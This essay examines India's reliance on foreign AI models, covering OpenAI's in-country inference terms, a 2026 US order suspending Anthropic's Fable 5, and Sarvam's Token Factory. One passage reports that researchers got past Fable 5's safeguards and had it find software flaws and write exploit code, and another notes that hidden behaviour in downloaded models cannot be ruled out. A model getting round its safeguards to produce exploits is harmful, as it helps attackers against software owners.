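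On 12 November OpenAI announced its own local inference. Nitin Bawankule, who leads its sales to Indian businesses, said some companies had held back from using AI for important work because they needed to process the information in India. Business Standard's *OpenAI to process AI requests in India to meet data localisation needs* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected particular interest from financial firms.

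The offer covers one model, GPT-6 Luna, and two interfaces, the Responses API and the Chat Completions API. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model without the ChatGPT app. Customers can send text and images and receive text, according to OpenAI's *Versionshinweise* (2026), the German edition of its release notes. The offer falls well short of OpenAI's promise in February to run its "most advanced models" in India. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra support data residency only in the United States and Europe, so Indian customers cannot even store their data for these models in India.

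Customers also need OpenAI's approval for Zero Data Retention. OpenAI normally keeps logs of requests and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse. Under Zero Data Retention, it leaves customers' content out of those logs, and customers are responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules. A less restrictive arrangement, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps most content out of the logs but lets customers use features that store data. It is enough for customers who want their data stored in India, but not for those who also want it processed there, according to Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026). Customers outside the United States must also sign a data retention amendment to their contract.

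OpenAI can withdraw Zero Data Retention for a particular customer and model if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must give written notice first. It may then keep content that its software flags as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. OpenAI also keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings.

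### A bank's loan files

Suppose an Indian bank wants summaries of its loan applications, each with salary slips, bank statements and a property valuation. The bank gets OpenAI's approval, signs the amendment and creates a project with India selected for both storage and processing. The bank's own software extracts the text from the documents, because OpenAI's hosted tools do not work with Indian processing and sending images needs further approval.

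The bank then sends the text to OpenAI's Indian address with an instruction such as "list the applicant's income, debts and missing documents". GPT-6 Luna processes it on GPUs in India and returns a summary, which the bank saves in its own system. OpenAI may keep an encrypted working copy for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model, so it can answer related requests faster.

Some information can still leave the country. OpenAI's guarantee excludes "system data", such as billing details and usage statistics. It also excludes the template a customer uses to specify the format of an answer. If the bank's template has a field called "overdue loans", OpenAI can store the field's name abroad, but not what the model writes in the field about a borrower.

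The bank would get much weaker protection if an employee uploaded the same file to ChatGPT Enterprise. In late October 2026, ChatGPT offered data storage in India but not inference there, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*.

| | GPT-6 Luna through the Indian API | ChatGPT Enterprise with Indian storage |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | In India | Possibly abroad |
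| Extracting text from a PDF | On the bank's own system | Possibly abroad |
| Saved files and conversations | On the bank's own system | With OpenAI, in India |
| Account and billing data | Possibly abroad | Possibly abroad |

The right-hand column applies to Tata's employees. Most of ChatGPT's Indian users have even less protection, because OpenAI offers data residency only to organisations and developers.

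Even with the Indian API, OpenAI keeps the weights and sets the price. It charges 10 per cent extra for regional storage or processing on models released since 5 March 2026. It has also lowered prices, cutting that of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent on 30 July, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). But the bank has no say in the next price change, and if it has rebuilt its lending process around GPT-6 Luna, switching will be expensive.

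OpenAI also decides when to replace or retire a model. For example, it shut down its video API in September 2026. If it retired the model the bank uses, the bank would have to test a new one on its loan files, even if the old one still worked well.

OpenAI also does not fully control who can use its models. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of "trusted partners" that the US government had approved. OpenAI planned a wider release within weeks and said such vetting should not become the norm. Servers in Mumbai would not protect the bank from a similar request.

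A bank that wants more control could download Sarvam's 105B model or OpenAI's own open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and run it on its own computers. It would have to pay for chips and engineers and use a weaker model than OpenAI's best. Either model might be good enough for summarising documents, and the bank could find out by testing both on a few hundred old files.

### Partner or rival

OpenAI bases its claim to be a partner on skills, jobs and the businesses that Indians can build with its models. The skills programme is the most concrete part. TCS became the first organisation outside the United States to offer OpenAI's certifications, and students will get the Edu licences. The training is useful, but it also teaches people to use OpenAI's products, which makes them more likely to choose those products later.

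OpenAI's case on jobs is weaker. Raji did not tell Business Standard how many people OpenAI's Indian teams employ. He expected AI to create new jobs and raise the level of work people do, but said OpenAI had not studied AI's effect on India's IT services industry. A company that offers itself as a national partner ought to have done so. That industry is where a coding tool like Codex could do the most damage to entry-level jobs, and OpenAI is selling Codex to TCS, one of the industry's largest employers.

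Developers have clearer reasons to welcome OpenAI. Raji called India one of OpenAI's largest developer markets and cited JioHotstar, a streaming service that uses OpenAI's technology to answer spoken questions about specific overs in a cricket match. A start-up can build something similar without training a model, and running OpenAI's models in India may help it sell to customers that could not send data abroad. While in Bengaluru, Raji also met founders of AI start-ups to learn what they needed and get investment ideas.

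OpenAI competes directly with companies that build models, most obviously in speech. Sarvam, Gnani and BharatGen build speech models with public support. In October OpenAI announced Hindi voices named Neer and Leher and better understanding of conversations that mix Hindi and English. It plans to extend voice to India's other major languages, starting with the most widely used, at a pace that depends on the supply of training data. OpenAI pays to license data from companies, some of them Indian, so it may also compete with the Mission's builders for recordings in languages where few exist.

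Raji said OpenAI was considering a distinct version of its products for India. It would emphasise voice, work better on unreliable connections and suit Android phones, which most Indians use. Indian start-ups might have hoped to win on these features, since an American company had less reason to care about them. The start-ups also have to compete with OpenAI's prices. A start-up that must rent GPUs, even at the Mission's subsidised rates, will find it hard to match a year of free ChatGPT Go.

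OpenAI and Sarvam also compete for customers in government and regulated industries. OpenAI said its Tata data centres would serve "mission-critical and government workloads", and Amazon pitched the August launch to financial services, health care and the public sector. Keeping data in India was one of the easiest arguments for buying from an Indian company. OpenAI can now offer that too, at least for some models, so Sarvam has to base its case on its weights, its prices or its performance in Indian languages.

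OpenAI's February announcement did not mention Sarvam, BharatGen or the Mission, and none of the partners it named are among the Mission's twelve builders. The partners are customers, universities and a company that provides space for OpenAI's servers, and they can gain a good deal from working with OpenAI. Joint work on models would be a different arrangement, such as training a model with an Indian team and letting that team keep the weights. OpenAI has already published the weights of GPT-OSS, so such an arrangement could be compatible with its business.

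## The dispute over dependence, June to December 2026

The Indian argument over foreign models became urgent on 12 June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two of them. Three days earlier, Anthropic, an American rival of OpenAI, had released Claude Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted organisations. An export-control order now required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

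### What Washington ordered

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working, so an Indian company that had built a product on Fable 5 could switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, but it had no time to prepare.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that this was routine defensive work, and that every other model the company tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day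 after a 19-day absence.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions on Anthropic's models if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

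The order did not apply to OpenAI, but the company restricted its release of GPT-5.6 later that month after two White House offices asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the general release was due on 9 July.

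Indian customers of OpenAI therefore waited about two weeks for a new model, while customers of Anthropic lost one they were already using. Losing a model is more serious than waiting for one, because it can stop work at a hospital or bank that relies on it.

### The response in Delhi

Within three days the Indian government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy. Citing an Economic Times story, Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the advice could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a separate programme, and that officials also wanted more data centres in India.

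The government also sought assurance from the US that India would have reliable access to AI technology. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, raised the issue in Washington on 25 June, during a summit on AI supply chains. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He said the Americans had explained how they would ensure that access "will not be an issue" for trusted partners.

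That assurance has limited value. Krishnan described an understanding rather than a signed agreement, and the order of 12 June had made no exception for friendly countries, applying to British and Japanese citizens as much as to Indians. Five days after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick lifted the controls on terms that let him reimpose them.

The brokerage Bernstein drew a stronger conclusion in a report that IANS's *India Must Build Its Own AI Models to Avoid Foreign Dependence* (2026) covered on 22 June. "AI is the next fighter jet," its analysts wrote. They expected governments to treat the best models as they treat nuclear technology and weapons, and warned that Indian firms might have to use systems "one or two generations" behind those in the US and China. A Bengaluru start-up with excellent engineers could still lose to a San Francisco competitor with a better model.

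The events of June support only part of this. Access to a new model was unreliable, but 19 days was too short for a one-generation gap to develop, and everyone in the United States lost access to Fable 5 too. Sarvam compared its own 105B model with OpenAI's previous generation, so an Indian firm that followed Bernstein's remedy and used only Indian models would fall behind immediately, even without an American order. The report is a better argument for keeping an Indian model in reserve than for relying on one.

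### "Exporting data and importing intelligence"

Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam argues that dependence on foreign AI harms India even if nobody cuts off its access. He told the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November that when an Indian asks a foreign AI system a question, the data leaves the country and helps to train better models abroad, which then attract more Indian users. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He compared this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth, and warned that India could become a "digital colony".

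Under the policy it adopted in 2023, OpenAI may train on conversations in the consumer versions of ChatGPT, free or paid, unless the user turns this off in the settings. It does not train on what organisations send through ChatGPT Enterprise or the API unless they choose to share it. Raghavan's description therefore fits most of ChatGPT's Indian users, who are presumably consumers and may never have opened that setting, but not TCS staff using ChatGPT Enterprise or a bank sending loan files through the API.

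The comparison with cotton is also imperfect. Once a Lancashire mill bought cotton, an Indian weaver could no longer use it, whereas a conversation in Odia can train any number of models. But OpenAI has the conversation and Sarvam does not, which matters because text in India's smaller languages is scarce. If the loss of data is the main problem, India could address it more cheaply by changing the rules on data than by building a new model. It could require companies to ask users before training on their conversations, or help users donate them to a public collection.

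Raghavan has a commercial interest in the argument, since Sarvam sells the alternative, but his point about who profits is still valid. Indians who pay for ChatGPT and leave the training setting on give OpenAI their data as well as their money.

### Building on other people's models

Satyen Bordoloi, a columnist for the technology site Sify, thinks India should stop trying to catch the leading laboratories. The race "already has too many players", costs too much and moves too fast for a newcomer, he argues in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026). He points to the rise of the internet, when India built a large services industry on existing computers and networks. One of his examples of doing the same with AI is medical screening in places without a radiologist.

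The costs support him. In the first ten months of 2026, Sarvam raised about half of what the first phase of OpenAI's planned data centre with Tata would cost, excluding chips.

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys and architect of the Aadhaar identity system, also focuses on how Indians will use AI. He believes voice is the only practical interface for "true digital equality" in India, Business Standard reported. His view doesn't settle who should train the models. Raghavan also wants AI to be "voice first", and a farmer asking about crop insurance over a basic phone needs a system that understands her dialect, regardless of who built it.

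Bernstein's analysts object that by focusing on applications, India would give up control of a critical layer of technology. They trace the preference for applications to India's history in IT services, which left it without the large consumer platforms that supply training data elsewhere. The internet is a less reassuring precedent than Bordoloi suggests, because no one could withdraw its basic protocols from Indian programmers, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in an afternoon.

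Using several suppliers reduces that risk without removing it. TCS is buying ChatGPT for its staff and also has an agreement to give Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees. If OpenAI or Anthropic raises its prices or has an outage, TCS can move work to the other. But if an American order covered both companies, TCS would need a third supplier.

### Protecting the most important uses

Some officials would insist on Indian control only where losing a model would be most dangerous, which is cheaper than trying to match OpenAI at everything. An advertising agency that lost its AI model for 19 days would lose some business, while an air-defence unit that depended on one might be unable to do its job. Despite its broad warning, Bernstein also suggested that India build specialised models for health care, industry and defence using data that foreign companies do not have.

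Deciding what to include is difficult. Defence is an easy case, but a long failure in payments or hospital records could hurt far more people than the loss of many military applications. A weaker Indian model can also do damage, for example by missing flaws in a power station's software. Officials would therefore have to test models on each task, and keep a tested Indian model in reserve where a foreign one is much better.

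Defence is also where training a model from scratch has its clearest advantage over downloading one. The armed forces could run a Chinese open-weight model on a network with no outside connection, and Beijing could not switch it off. But they could not be sure what its developers had trained it to do, because current testing methods cannot rule out hidden behaviour. With a model trained in India, they could at least inspect the training data and question the engineers.

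### Token Factory

In the same week as Raghavan's speech, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service for running other companies' models, many of them Chinese. Customers can use several models through one connection, without renting or managing GPUs, and pay for the tokens they process. Bordoloi dates the launch to 16 November, while Business Standard dates the company's announcement to the 17th.

According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), a control system sends each request to available GPUs in India. The model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer. If the customer sends the same material again, the model can use a cache instead of reprocessing it.

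Sarvam's documentation page for one of the Chinese models, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017*, shows how much caching saves. Until the end of 2026, Sarvam charges ₹14 per million tokens for new input, ₹0.25 for cached input and ₹55 for output. A lawyer who uploads a 30,000-token contract would pay 42 paise for the model to read it and less than one paisa each time a further question uses the cached copy, plus the charge for the answers.

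Bordoloi counted eight models, six of them Chinese and one Sarvam's own. Business Standard named seven:

| Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | India |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | China |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | China |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | United States |

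Bordoloi also listed Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which would bring the total to eight, six of them Chinese. Sarvam's documentation confirms DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the full count comes from these press reports.

Critics asked why a company the state had chosen to build Indian models was selling Chinese ones. Bordoloi, who mostly defended Sarvam, wrote that public money was in a way subsidising GPUs that mainly ran Chinese models, and mentioned concerns about data security. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan called the questions legitimate, arguing that a company that takes public support must answer for the capabilities it was supposed to develop.

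Sarvam's founders answered that investors had paid for the chips. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) that the Mission's subsidy had gone towards training the 105B model, and that the government had paid it to the cloud providers rather than to Sarvam. The government supported this account, denying any misuse of the Mission's help and saying Sarvam's commercial services were separate, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), a Hindi report of 25 November.

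The subsidy freed Sarvam's own money for other chips, but it was worth only about 3 per cent of what Sarvam raised from investors in 2026, so it can't account for much of the new service.

Kumar also argued that selling tokens would help pay for model-building. Sarvam said it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Its income depends heavily on the mix. Suppose that 80 per cent of the tokens come from the cache, 15 per cent are new input and 5 per cent are output. At the introductory prices:

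360 billion cached tokens × ₹0.25 per million = ₹90,000

67.5 billion input tokens × ₹14 per million = ₹945,000

22.5 billion output tokens × ₹55 per million = ₹1,237,500

That comes to about ₹2.3 million a day, or ₹83 crore a year, before Sarvam pays for chips and electricity. The yearly amount is less than 3 per cent of what the company raised in 2026. On these assumptions, income from DeepSeek's model will not finance the trillion-parameter model Sarvam plans to build next, though more customers and higher prices could change that.

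Raghavan also argued that running the models in India keeps customers' data there. This answers the worry that a Chinese company might collect the data, provided Sarvam secures its own systems. It does not change what the models learned in China, including how they answer questions about the disputed border.

Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam had already presented an inference platform in July, alongside its plans for the trillion-parameter model, so the service was not a sudden change of direction. Sarvam's own research also draws on Chinese work. NVIDIA describes the memory-saving method in Sarvam's larger model as similar to the one in DeepSeek-V3. Sarvam would have betrayed its public role if it had stopped building models, but Kumar said it had not stopped. Renting out good models in the meantime is a sensible business.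 The founders' mistake was to warn so broadly about foreign models while preparing to sell them.

### What a foreign owner can take back

Token Factory reduces India's dependence on foreign companies in a way that OpenAI's local inference does not, because DeepSeek cannot delete weights that Sarvam has already downloaded. OpenAI can still stop serving GPT-6 Luna in India, and the US government can order it to do so.

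| | OpenAI's closed model, run in India | Foreign open-weight model, run in India | Sarvam 105B, run in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the foreign developer switch off the current version? | Yes | No | There is none |
| Can it withhold the next version? | Yes | Yes | There is none |
| Can an Indian team retrain it freely? | No | Usually, depending on the licence | Yes |
| Does it need imported chips? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

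The risk with an open-weight model would take longer to appear. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its weights, Sarvam could keep running the last version while competitors abroad moved on to better models. India would then need its own engineers to improve the model, which is a good reason to keep training them at home. The Indian government could also ban Chinese models, as it did TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020.

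Token Factory customers do not hold the weights either, and Sarvam can drop a model or raise its price, as OpenAI can. But customers could download the same model or find another company to run it, which is impossible with GPT-6 Luna. Token Factory also accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can switch by changing the address and model name, then testing the results.

A ban on chip exports would affect all three choices, though more slowly than the order of 12 June affected Anthropic's customers. GPUs already in Indian data centres would keep running, but Indian companies could not replace or add to them.

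### What the government is weighing

On 9 November Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government would probably encourage the use of Indian models in critical state-run sectors, such as defence and aerospace. Unnamed senior officials said it might ask some central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. The government has not ordered this so far. The officials described only one step, a request that defence bodies and some other sectors, which are already developing their own isolated systems, review how they could use models from the Mission.

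The Indian models may not be ready. One official said some had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading foreign models, but the report cited no test to support the figure. Several of the Mission's companies, including Gnani, Fractal and Tech Mahindra, expect to need another 12 to 15 months to release models. Banning all foreign systems before then could leave departments with poor tools or lead staff to use ChatGPT on their own phones. A better first step would be to require every critical service to show it can keep working without its foreign model.

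The Economic Times reported in September that the government is also considering a fund of about ₹20,000 crore for frontier AI, nearly twice the Mission's five-year budget. If the whole fund went to renting H100s at the Mission's lowest bid of ₹139 an hour, it would pay for about 164,000 of them for a year, or some 80 times the computing that the Mission allotted to Sarvam. The real number would be smaller because the fund would also have to cover salaries and data. Indian builders cannot yet plan a training run around the fund because it is still a proposal.
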